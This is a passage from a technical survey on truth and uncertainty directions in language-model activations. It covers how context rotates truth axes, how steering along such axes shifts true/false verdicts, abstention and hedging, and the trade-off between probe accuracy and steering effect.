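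Different instructions, such as asking for "TRUE or FALSE", gave axes similar to one another and improved transfer in some cases. At layer 25, the average AUROC of the one-operation probe on the three simple city tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the two-operation probe, which had transferred poorly without an instruction, reached 0.96. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly when probes trained on counting were tested on simple facts.

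The rotation depended heavily on the word "Answer". When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer", the axis was close to the one without any instruction. When they kept "Answer" but replaced the question with "Green table running bright.", the axis still moved, though less, and transfer didn't improve. One explanation is that the model is about to output a verdict after "Answer:", so a probe there reads the prepared reply, while a probe at the end of a bare statement reads something the model computed about the sentence. This would fit Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment, in which the end of the statement and the end of the prompt both affected the verdict but seemed to hold different information.

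Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) corrupted the statements themselves and tested whether truth probes still worked. They concluded, in the words of their subtitle, that "Truthfulness Representations Rely on Superficial Resemblance". Poulis and colleagues count the study as further evidence that truth probes are more fragile than people had assumed. But a corrupted name can also be harder for the model to recognise, so a lower score could mean that the axis had moved or that the model could no longer retrieve the fact.

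### Premises and other context

Whether a statement is true can depend on the sentences before it. "The children are wet" has no fixed truth value on its own, but it is true of a picture of four children playing in water. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether truth probes take account of this context. They used picture descriptions and school science questions with Llama-2 7B and 13B and two versions of OLMo-7B.

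In their first experiment, they changed the premise and measured the probability that a probe assigned to the hypothesis following it. The results below are for science questions in Llama-2-7B, using two logistic regression probes, one trained without premises and the other trained with premises marked as correct.

| Premise before the hypothesis | Trained without premises: hypothesis follows / conflicts | Trained with premises: hypothesis follows / conflicts |
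|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Marked "correct" | 0.78 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.10 |
| Marked "incorrect" | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.60 / 0.40 |

Even the probe trained without premises responded to them in the right direction, and it was 93% accurate when they were present. But it also responded to text that should have made no difference. On average, a premise whose characters had been replaced with random ones changed the hypothesis's probability 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise changed it 0.90 times as much. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. The ratios measure the size of the change but not its direction. The probe can be accurate despite this sensitivity because a relevant premise mostly moves the probability towards the right answer, while irrelevant text can move it either way.

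A model could reasonably treat a premise marked "incorrect" as false, or it could ignore the marking and rely on its own information, since a premise such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is true however it is marked. In the table, the probabilities with "incorrect" premises lie between those for the other two cases, so the probes did neither consistently. In later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version responded more strongly to the marking than the base version did.

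The picture descriptions are a less reliable test because the wording of a hypothesis often reveals its label. One probe was 63% accurate on them while hardly responding to the premises.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, directly measured how context changes the geometry. For each statement, they prompted the model to support or refute it, with and without a relevant passage. They defined a truth vector as the activation before the true reply minus the activation before the false one. They compared the vectors with and without the passage in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

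In early layers the two vectors were almost perpendicular. In the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models the angle began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15, while in the two smaller models it was smallest between layers 20 and 25. The angle never reached zero, and in three of the models it grew again in later layers, both when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training and for a set of political claims. Context also usually lengthened the vectors. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, their relative length was between 1.01 and 1.34 depending on the dataset, but for Mistral-Nemo-12B it fell as low as 0.85.

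Relevant passages often changed the vectors more than random text did. In the two larger models, the difference was often in the angle. For political claims, a relevant passage turned the vector 12 to 14 degrees further than random text in Llama and 18 to 21 degrees further in Mistral. In the smaller models, the difference was mainly in length. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that smaller models have too few dimensions to give each context its own direction, but the four models come from four different families, so size may not be the reason. For dense legal texts, relevant and random passages often had similar effects on the angle.

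However, these vectors may have little to do with truth. The true reply supports a true statement and refutes a false one, so changing a statement's label would only reverse both of its vectors, leaving the angle between them and their relative length the same. The measurements show how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. They don't show that an axis fitted to true and false statements stops working when context is added, and the probe that Schouten and colleagues trained without premises kept working.

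Schouten and colleagues also tested whether a premise's position along a truth axis affects how the model processes the hypothesis after it. For premises marked "correct", they shifted Llama-2-13B's activations towards "false" in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. They did not edit the activations over the hypothesis, and they read its probability along the same axis. Hypotheses that follow from the premise became up to about ten percentage points less probable, and those that conflict with it became more probable. The logistic regression axis had a smaller effect than the difference-in-means axis. The model therefore uses something along these axes when it processes the next sentence, but a shift of ten points leaves most of the premise's influence unexplained.

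## What happens when activations are moved along the axis

A probe can perfectly detect a property in activations that the model never uses for its answer. Suppose a layer holds a statement's truth value in two coordinates, and later layers use only the second. A probe on either coordinate separates true from false statements, but changing the first has no effect on the output. Steering along each coordinate would show which one affects the output. Schouten and colleagues ran this kind of test when they shifted a premise towards "false".

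### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark steered a model's classification of statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false. As in their patching experiment, the prompt gave two labelled statements before the one to classify. They added a truth axis to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, at the statement's last word and full stop, in the layers that patching had identified. The axes came from statements about cities or numbers, so an effect could not depend on the topic or template of the training data.

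The length of the added vector matters as much as its direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each axis θ so that

p(μ⁻ + θ) = p(μ⁺),

where p is the probe's output, μ⁻ the mean activation of the false training statements and μ⁺ that of the true ones. As far as the probe can tell, adding θ turns the average false statement into the average true one. For the difference in means, θ is simply μ⁺ − μ⁻. For logistic regression it is usually shorter, because it only has to cover the part of that distance the probe measures. In the earlier example with a nuisance feature, the difference in means was (2, 0) and the corrected weights were (5, −4). Scaling the weights by this rule gives about (1.22, −0.98), which moves the activation only 61% as far along the truth direction and pushes the other coordinate by almost as much.

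The scaling is also inexact. Marks and Tegmark added θ at every layer in the chosen group, and each layer's activations include what was added at earlier layers, so the final shift can exceed θ.

They measured the result with the normalized indirect effect. PD⁻ is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over false statements, PD⁺ is the same average over true statements, and PD⁻\* is the average over false statements after steering. The effect is

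(PD⁻\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻).

For example, suppose the gap is −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the gap for false statements to +0.56. The effect is then 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. For steering in the other direction, true and false swap places in the formula.

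The table gives both effects for each axis, false to true first and true to false second.

| Training data | 13B, difference in means | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | .77 / .90 | .13 / .19 | .58 / .89 | .55 / .99 |
| Cities and negated cities | .85 / .97 | .33 / .52 | .81 / .95 | .61 / 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | .71 / .79 | .28 / .27 | .67 / 1.01 | .61 / .96 |
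| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | .26 / .53 | .07 / .13 | .66 / 1.03 | .54 / 1.02 |
| "Likely" (probable or improbable text) | .70 / .54 | .05 / .08 | .68 / .27 | .18 / .46 |

In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference in means from city statements had an effect of .77, and logistic regression had an effect of only .13. With the gaps in the example above, difference in means would raise false statements from −0.8 to +0.43, reversing the average verdict, while logistic regression would raise them only to −0.59. The truth probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, so accuracy is a poor guide to how much an axis affects the output. Some of the difference in effect, however, may arise because the scaling rule gives logistic regression a shorter vector. The two methods were much closer in the 70-billion-parameter model.

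Marks and Tegmark also found that a more accurate probe can have a smaller effect. Training on "smaller than" statements as well as "larger than" ones made their probes better at classifying Spanish statements, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the effect of the difference in means from .71 to .26. They call this surprising and do not explain it.

The strangest result involves the "likely" axis, which classifies true and false statements poorly but had an effect of .70 when added to false statements in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because the true Spanish statements in the test are also the probable ones, but they list the result as an open question. Scaling may also contribute, since the vector's length depends on the distance between probable and improbable text, which could be larger than the distance between true and false statements. Repeating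 the test on negated Spanish statements, where the true ones tend to be improbable, would help show whether the model's verdict changes because of probability.

### Steering towards truthful answers

A few months before this work, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had used steering to make a model's own answers more truthful. They trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, using right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token the model generated, added

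ασθ

to each head's output, where θ is a truth axis of length one, σ the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α the strength. They set α to 15, which takes a head's output far outside its normal range.

In the best-known result, steering raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers Alpaca wrote, and the score is the share they rated truthful multiplied by the share they rated informative. Steering had much less effect on how Alpaca ranked answers it was given. In the multiple-choice version of the test, which checks whether the model gives a true answer the highest probability, accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%.

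The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness partly because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and stronger steering made this reply more common. Steering raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6% in Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, but judging by its scores, the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%. Steering was also less effective than putting examples in the prompt. With 5% of the questions to learn from, LLaMA-7B scored 43.5% with steering, 49.5% with examples in the prompt, and 51.4% with both.

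Li and colleagues also compared axes, choosing the best steering strength for each. They measured side effects on ordinary web text with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if steering leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move further from their original values.

| Axis added to LLaMA-7B | TruthfulQA score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 0 |
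| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The difference in means clearly outperformed the probe weights, but it also disturbed the model more than four times as much. These figures alone don't show whether it is a better direction or whether the model just tolerates a larger shift along it.

### The best axis to read and the best axis to steer

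Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed this ambiguity by comparing axes at the same side effect. They measured the KL divergence on neutral Wikipedia sentences and adjusted each axis's strength until the divergence reached a fixed value. They also tested a whole range of axes between the two usual choices:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

Σ is the covariance within the groups, as in the corrected weights described earlier, and I is the identity matrix, so λ is a constant added to the diagonal. A small λ corrects fully for the covariance, and a very large one gives the plain difference in means. In the example with the nuisance feature, the axis is proportional to (5 + λ, −4). This gives (5, −4) when λ is 0, (10, −4) when λ is 5, and (55, −4) when λ is 50, which is almost exactly the truth direction.

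Sadeghi and Becker tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters from different developers, using TruthfulQA for truth and Yelp reviews for sentiment. In all six combinations of model and property, the best probe had a λ close to the average variance of the activations, which is 5 in the example. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best with a λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which puts the axis much closer to the difference in means. Across ten depths in each model, the best λ for steering was at least as large as the best λ for probing in 59 of 60 cases.

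With side effects held equal, moving activations along the best probe's axis shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as moving them along the difference in means. For sentiment, the two axes steered about equally well, and an axis between them steered 27% to 56% better. That advantage vanished in two models and shrank in the third when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering, so it is probably weak evidence about sentiment itself.

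In the example, the two axes differ because the probe has to cancel the nuisance, which the weights (5, −4) do by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. But the nuisance raises or lowers both coordinates together, so adding (5, −4) to an activation moves it to a region where activations seldom occur. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of all the activations, true and false together, gives the direction in which activations actually change as the probe's score rises. The matrix has rows (6, 4) and (4, 5), so the product is (14, 0), the direction of the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker use this identity, which holds in general for the fully corrected weights, to explain the result for truthfulness.

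They also transferred axes between models using linear maps fitted to neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe, while a transferred difference in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. Steering lost a larger share than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the loss could be because the maps fitted the truth and sentiment texts less well than neutral text.

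### Axes labelled by what patching does

Whereas the labels behind these axes describe texts, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, labelled activations by their effect. They had a model solve a problem step by step in writing and saved the activation at every token it wrote. They then gave it the same problem with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced the activation at the end of that prompt with one of the saved ones. They labelled the saved activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.

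The study covers 25 tasks, from arithmetic to film recommendations, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 17% of activations in Llama and 28% in Qwen were labeled as recovering. Linear probes predicted this label on held-out questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, and they partly transferred to other tasks.

For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas computed the mean of the recovering activations minus half the mean of the failed ones. They then rotated the activation at the end of the direct prompt to point in the direction of this vector, keeping its length the same, and had the model generate an answer.

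| Method | Llama accuracy | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotation towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotation towards the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

After rotation, answers averaged 19 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the written reasoning. But the method can't be used to answer new questions, because its labels require the correct answer. The procedure tries many activations for each question, keeps those that produced the right answer, and averages them. On a yes-no question whose answer is "yes", any activation that pushes the model towards "yes" counts as recovering the correct answer, so the resulting direction may contain little more than the answer. This would also explain why the average direction for a task has no benefit, since pushes towards "yes" and "no" would cancel.

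That can't be the whole explanation, because on school mathematics problems Llama wrote about 39 tokens of working after the rotation, so the direction did not simply supply a finished answer there. Still, when the researchers tried to predict a question's direction from the prompt alone, the model did no better than when it answered immediately. A probe can detect something that the recovering activations share across questions, but nobody has yet turned it into a shared axis that makes the model solve those questions.

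### Confidence and the decision to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model uses its confidence when it decides to answer or abstain. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each and recorded the probability it gave its chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining, which the model chose 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round predicted these decisions, with about ten times the effect of any alternative, such as the question's difficulty or wording. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

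Researchers tested for a causal effect by steering Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are accessible. They ranked the questions the model had answered correctly by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, and took 25 from each end of the ranking. The axis was the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the end of the prompt. They then added or subtracted this axis from the model's activations on 500 other questions.

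| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The accuracy column does not show how much the number of errors changed. The model answered 43% of all questions wrongly with the strongest push towards high confidence, compared with 14% with the strongest push towards low confidence. It also gave more correct answers when pushed towards high confidence (50% compared with 20%).

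This is good evidence that the axis controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it does so through confidence. The chosen answer had an average probability of 0.64 in one group of questions and 0.29 in the other, while abstaining had an average probability of 0.12 and 0.27. Because the groups differed in both, the axis could represent a tendency to abstain, with confidence in the answer playing a smaller part. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns a given confidence into a decision. But the model always picks its most probable option, so it abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than every answer. The shift they measured is therefore close to being the decision itself, so its large share of the effect is unsurprising.

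Computing the axis from the first round, where the model could not abstain, would have been a cleaner test. The researchers instead followed the usual practice of computing an axis in the context where they would apply it. Their evidence that confidence matters separately comes mainly from the predictions across rounds and from a further experiment with GPT-4o. In that experiment, they gave the model an explicit confidence threshold, and both the threshold and the model's first-round confidence affected whether it answered.

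Sadeghi and Becker's results on trivia questions suggest that such steering can make a model withhold an uncertain guess but does much less to prevent mistakes the model makes consistently. They asked each question six times and split the errors into uncertain and confident ones by how often the model repeated the same wrong answer. Steering towards "unknown" raised the three models' abstention rates by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on the uncertain errors, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points on the confident ones. Steering along random axes with the same side effect raised the rates by 7, 9 and 1 points on the uncertain errors. Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a correct one, even where one of the repeated attempts had been right.

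### What a successful intervention leaves open

A strong steering effect does not establish that the model represents truth along the axis used, because steering can succeed along many different axes. If only movement along one direction affects the output, a shift at 60 degrees to that direction has the same effect when it is twice as long. The perpendicular part of that shift is 1.7 times as long as the useful part and may change something else. Results from the 70-billion-parameter model are consistent with this. Axes were fitted by different methods to cities and to number comparisons, and shifts along almost all of them turned "true" into "false" with an effect close to 1.

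Comparing axes when their side effects are equal helps narrow the choice, but the result depends on how side effects are measured. Sadeghi and Becker point out that two axes can disturb neutral sentences equally and still disturb a particular task by different amounts. Moving activations the same distance along a random axis is a useful second check, because it shows how much of the change would occur regardless of direction. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the random axis caused almost no change.

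Steering also shows how the model responds to altered activations, which may differ from how it normally works. For example, a coordinate might have nearly the same value for every statement, and so play no part in how the model normally tells true from false, yet reverse the verdict when pushed far enough. One way to check whether the model uses an axis is to give every statement the same position along it and see whether the model's verdicts get worse. If they don't, the model may still use the axis but be able to rely on others without it, since Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular axes that each separated the same labels.

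## An axis for the uncertainty a model expresses

A model with no good answer to a question can abstain or give a hedged answer. Ji and colleagues looked for an axis that controls how much doubt a model's wording conveys. They then used it to make models hedge or refuse instead of giving wrong answers with no sign of doubt.

### Measuring expressed and semantic uncertainty

Expressed uncertainty is high when a listener would doubt the claim after hearing the answer. Ji and colleagues estimated it with a judge model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which reads a question and an answer and returns a decisiveness score between 0 and 1. Expressed uncertainty is one minus this score, averaged over several sampled answers to the question. In the examples included in the judge's prompt, an answer that begins "I think" and names one episode of a television series scores 0.8, an answer that leaves two episodes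 open scores 0.5, and "I don't know which episode you're referring to" scores 0. The method therefore treats a refusal as the most uncertain answer possible rather than as a separate kind of reply.

To measure semantic uncertainty, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy

−Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when McDonald's sold a million burgers. Four answers said that the model didn't know the date, three named a year in the 1950s, and the other three each formed a group of their own, which gives an entropy of 1.42. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and ln 10, or about 2.30, if no two did. Dividing by 2.30 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where this question scores 0.62.

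Entropy can be low even when the answer is wrong. When asked to divide a third by a half, the same model answered 6 instead of two thirds, and all ten samples fell into one group. Entropy can also be low when the model expresses uncertainty. If it refuses ten times in the same way, the entropy is 0 but the expressed uncertainty is at its maximum. Ji and colleagues regard this case as an artefact of the measure, because refusing is a good response when the model doesn't know the answer.

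They used three sets of short factual questions: TriviaQA, written by trivia enthusiasts; NQ-Open, based on Wikipedia; and PopQA, generated from a database of people, places and works. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation between the two uncertainties was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA.

### An axis read before the answer exists

To get enough hedged answers, Ji and colleagues told the models to answer in one sentence and to hedge if they were uncertain. They ranked the questions by expressed uncertainty, took the two ends of the ranking, and recorded the activation at the last token of each question. In each layer, the axis is the difference in means, scaled to a length of one:

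r = (μ_uncertain − μ_certain) / ‖μ_uncertain − μ_certain‖.

At the question's last token, the model has not yet written any of its answer, so the axis must come from something in the question, or in how the model processes it, that precedes a hedged reply, rather than from words like "maybe" in the answer. One candidate is an unfamiliar name. If the models hedge mostly on questions about obscure people, an axis for obscurity would also separate the two groups. Steering is therefore needed to test whether the axis affects the wording of answers.

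The study covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In all three models, the two groups formed separate clusters from the middle layers onwards, though this is a fairly easy test because the questions came from the ends of the ranking. The axes from the three question sets also had high cosine similarity with one another in these layers. The researchers therefore steered in layers 15 to 31 of Llama and Mistral and layers 16 to 27 of Qwen.

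Adding αr to the activations at every token raised the uncertainty expressed in the answers, and subtracting αr lowered it, in every model and on every question set. An axis from TriviaQA had the same effect on the other two sets. In one example, Llama correctly named the Harlem as the third river around Manhattan, after the Hudson and the East River. At strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, its answer still named the Harlem but expressed uncertainty, and at 1.4 it replied that it was unable to verify the name. Hedging and refusing therefore lie along the same axis, as expected from the judge's scale.

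Qwen responded much less than the other two models. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the fixed length of the axis, since Qwen's activations are longer and its clusters further apart. A shift of 1 covers half the distance between clusters that are 2 units apart, but only a twentieth if they are 20 units apart. In later experiments, they capped the strength at 0.4 for Mistral, 1 for Llama and 3 for Qwen. They still list the difference in sensitivity between models as a question for future work.

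### Detecting wrong answers

Ji and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong and not a refusal. They reasoned that a model with high semantic but low expressed uncertainty is probably presenting a guess as a fact, so a detector should do better with both measures. They fitted a logistic regression to one or both and obtained these AUROCs:

| Model | Question set | Semantic | Expressed | Both |
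|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Llama | NQ-Open | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Llama | PopQA | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral | TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| Mistral | NQ-Open | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| Mistral | PopQA | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| Qwen | NQ-Open | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| Qwen | PopQA | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

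Using both measures always beat using semantic uncertainty alone, but for Llama on TriviaQA the gain was only 0.005. On PopQA the gain was 0.045 for Llama and 0.22 for Qwen, although Qwen's expressed uncertainty alone did just as well as both measures together. Llama's accuracy on PopQA didn't improve (81.2% with semantic uncertainty, 81.1% with both).

Refusals may account for part of the gain. A refusal is by definition never a hallucination. Expressed uncertainty identifies refusals almost automatically, whereas their semantic entropy can be high or low. In all three models the gain was largest on PopQA, where refusals were most common. Llama refused 43% of PopQA questions, compared with 5% on TriviaQA.

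Sampling ten answers per question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained linear probes to predict both uncertainties from the question's last token. With the predicted values, Llama's AUROC was 0.735 on TriviaQA, 0.748 on PopQA and only 0.572 on NQ-Open. A system could therefore flag some risky questions before the model starts to answer.

### Setting the steering strength for each question

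Adding the same amount of doubt to every answer would also spoil the good ones. Ji and colleagues therefore steered only when their detector predicted a hallucination, and set the strength from the mismatch between the two uncertainties:

α(x) = clip(SU(x) − VU(x), 0, α_max).

SU is the semantic uncertainty of question x on the scale from 0 to 1, VU is its expressed uncertainty, and clip limits values to the range from 0 to the cap. If SU is 0.62 and VU is 0.10, the gap is 0.52, which Mistral's cap reduces to 0.4. If SU is 0.3 and VU is 0.5, the gap is negative, so the strength is 0. The method can make an answer sound less sure but never more sure. It also does not correct a consistent error, such as the sum with the answer 6, because the semantic uncertainty is 0.

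The formula seems to be incomplete for some models. Both uncertainties lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1, and a cap of 3 for Qwen would have no effect unless the researchers also scaled the gap up.

The table shows averages over the three question sets, as percentages of all questions. Before steering, almost every wrong answer was confident, so one column covers both wrong answers and confident wrong answers.

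| Model | Wrong, before | Confidently wrong, after | Wrong in any tone, after | Refused, before / after | Correct, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 19.1 / 27.9 | 48.5 / 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 35.4 | 7.8 / 21.2 | 45.3 / 43.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 16.2 / 22.1 | 35.7 / 34.9 |
| Llama 70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 6.1 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 62.9 |

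The rate of confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average in relative terms. Mistral had the largest fall, 17.8 points, from 46.9% to 29.1%. Wrong answers that disappeared account for 11.5 of those points (46.9 − 35.4), and answers that are still wrong but now hedged account for the other 6.3 (35.4 − 29.1).

On balance, refusals replaced the lost wrong answers, along with a few correct ones. Refusals rose by 13.4 points, while wrong answers fell by 11.5 points and correct answers by 1.9, so Mistral gave about six fewer wrong answers for each correct answer it lost. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose from 49% to 55%. This exchange may suit a medical assistant but not a quiz partner, and Ji and colleagues say that the best balance depends heavily on the application.

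The averages also hide a large difference between question sets. On TriviaQA, Mistral's confident errors fell by 10.5 points, and 7.1 points of that drop came from errors it now hedged. On PopQA they fell by 31.5 points, but 25.7 points came from errors that disappeared, while refusals rose from 15% to 44%. The researchers wanted the models to express degrees of doubt instead of declining to answer, but on PopQA Mistral reduced its confident errors mostly by declining.

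The model lost some correct answers because of how semantic uncertainty was measured. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, it repeatedly named Auroras Encore but gave different jockeys and finishing times. The measure counted these as different answers, which gave an entropy of 1.83. The researchers therefore steered the model to express high uncertainty, and it replied that it had no access to real-time data.

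A control experiment on the smaller Llama model suggests that the axis is not responsible for all of the effect. Ji and colleagues replaced the axis with random vectors of the same strength on the flagged questions and measured the share of confident wrong answers.

| Question set | No steering | Random vectors | Uncertainty axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
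| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

On TriviaQA, random vectors produced about three quarters of the reduction, so most of the benefit there came from disturbing the model on questions it was likely to get wrong. On the other two sets, they produced 36% and 40% of the reduction, so the axis clearly matters there.

Steering also raised the correlation between Mistral's semantic and expressed uncertainty from 0.28 to 0.60. The procedure makes some increase likely, because it adds doubt exactly where semantic uncertainty exceeds expressed uncertainty. Expressed uncertainty rose from 0.20 to 0.50 on wrong answers and from 0.06 to 0.10 on correct ones, which is better evidence that the added doubt was mostly warranted.

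### A judge that both labels and evaluates

The same kind of judge supplied the labels for the axis and scored the steered answers. If its labels and scores depend on some other property, such as length or politeness, the axis could encode that property. Steering could then change that property, and the scores would show a change in uncertainty.

To test this, Ji and colleagues labelled the answers without a judge. They wrote a list of typical expressions of doubt, such as "No idea, sorry", and used a separate model that turns sentences into vectors to measure how similar each answer was to these expressions. From the middle layers onwards, the resulting axis was close to the original, and steering Llama along it on TriviaQA raised the judge's uncertainty scores as before. Using two other judges, from the Mixtral and Qwen families, also gave similar axes.

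These checks make it unlikely that the axis reflects a quirk of one judge. They don't separate hedging from refusing, because the list contains many phrases that amount to refusals, and a judge still scored the steered answers. A judge may also give a lower decisiveness score to an answer it recognises as wrong, although it is instructed to consider only the wording. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test for this, in which a judge scores sentences saying that a named person believes an everyday event is, for example, "likely". No outsider could verify these events, so the judge can't use its own knowledge and its scores can only reflect the hedging word.

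This evidence suggests that the axis controls how sure the model sounds but does not improve its knowledge. The share of correct answers fell in all twelve combinations of model and question set, including those with the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Hedging, abstaining and stating a number

A model can also express doubt as a number, such as "60% confident", and later studies tested whether the same mechanism controls words, refusals and numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared all three in Qwen3-4B. They used short stories in which a pencil is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the model should say that the pencil is in the third. If it rules out only one, the model should say that the pencil might be there. The doubt comes from the logic of the story, so an unfamiliar name can't be the cause.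 In the uncertain stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

The researchers then used a transcoder, a tool that approximates part of a layer's computation with many features, few of which are active at once. They picked the 20 features that contributed most to words like "might" and tripled their activity on the stories where the model had been overconfident. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and changed 30 of 82 wrongly confident answers to "I don't know", but it moved only one of 241 overconfident scores below 5.

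Mazzaccara and colleagues say that their results confirm Ji and colleagues' linear dimension. The results support a shared mechanism for hedging and abstaining, but the researchers tested only one small model and did not compute a difference-in-means axis or compare their features with one. The result for numbers is also ambiguous. The model already gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95 on those errors, so a moderate push may have been too weak to change the score.

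Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, built an axis for numerical confidence in base models from the same three families. Ji and colleagues had varied the question under a fixed prompt, but Miao and Ungar asked each question under 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence. They then subtracted the mean activation for low stated confidence from the mean for high stated confidence. Question difficulty therefore can't explain the axis, but the axis may partly encode the instruction to sound cautious or confident.

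Miao and Ungar's results complicate the explanation for Qwen's weak response. They scaled the axis to the average length of each model's activations, which should solve the problem that Ji and colleagues described. Steering then raised Qwen's average stated confidence from 29% to 93% on mathematics problems, but only from 62% to 77% on MMLU. On MMLU, it raised Llama's from 19% to 88% and Mistral's from 26% to 98%. Miao and Ungar point out that Qwen starts with higher stated confidence, which leaves less room to raise it. But that doesn't explain why steering towards low confidence lowered Qwen's average on MMLU by only about 4 points, compared with 30 for Llama. An axis built only from mathematics problems also shifted stated confidence on MMLU, again least in Qwen (from 58% to 69%).

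Miao and Ungar also avoided the refusal trade-off. They had the model state its confidence in one run and solve the problem in another, and steered only the first. For each question, a probe predicted how often the model would be right, and they chose the steering strength that usually produces that level of stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Mistral's average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. Steering did not reduce the number of correct answers, since the model solved the problems without it. However, all the new information in the stated number comes from the probe, so the user could instead be shown the probe's prediction without steering the model.

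### Whether one axis is enough

In some experiments, an axis built from a model's stated confidence changes more than the confidence it states. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter models that write out long reasoning before they answer. These models often reach an answer, doubt it and start checking again. At each of these points, the researchers asked for a confidence score from 0 to 9. They then built the axis by taking the difference between the mean activations for high and low scores. Within each model, axes from five datasets had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85.

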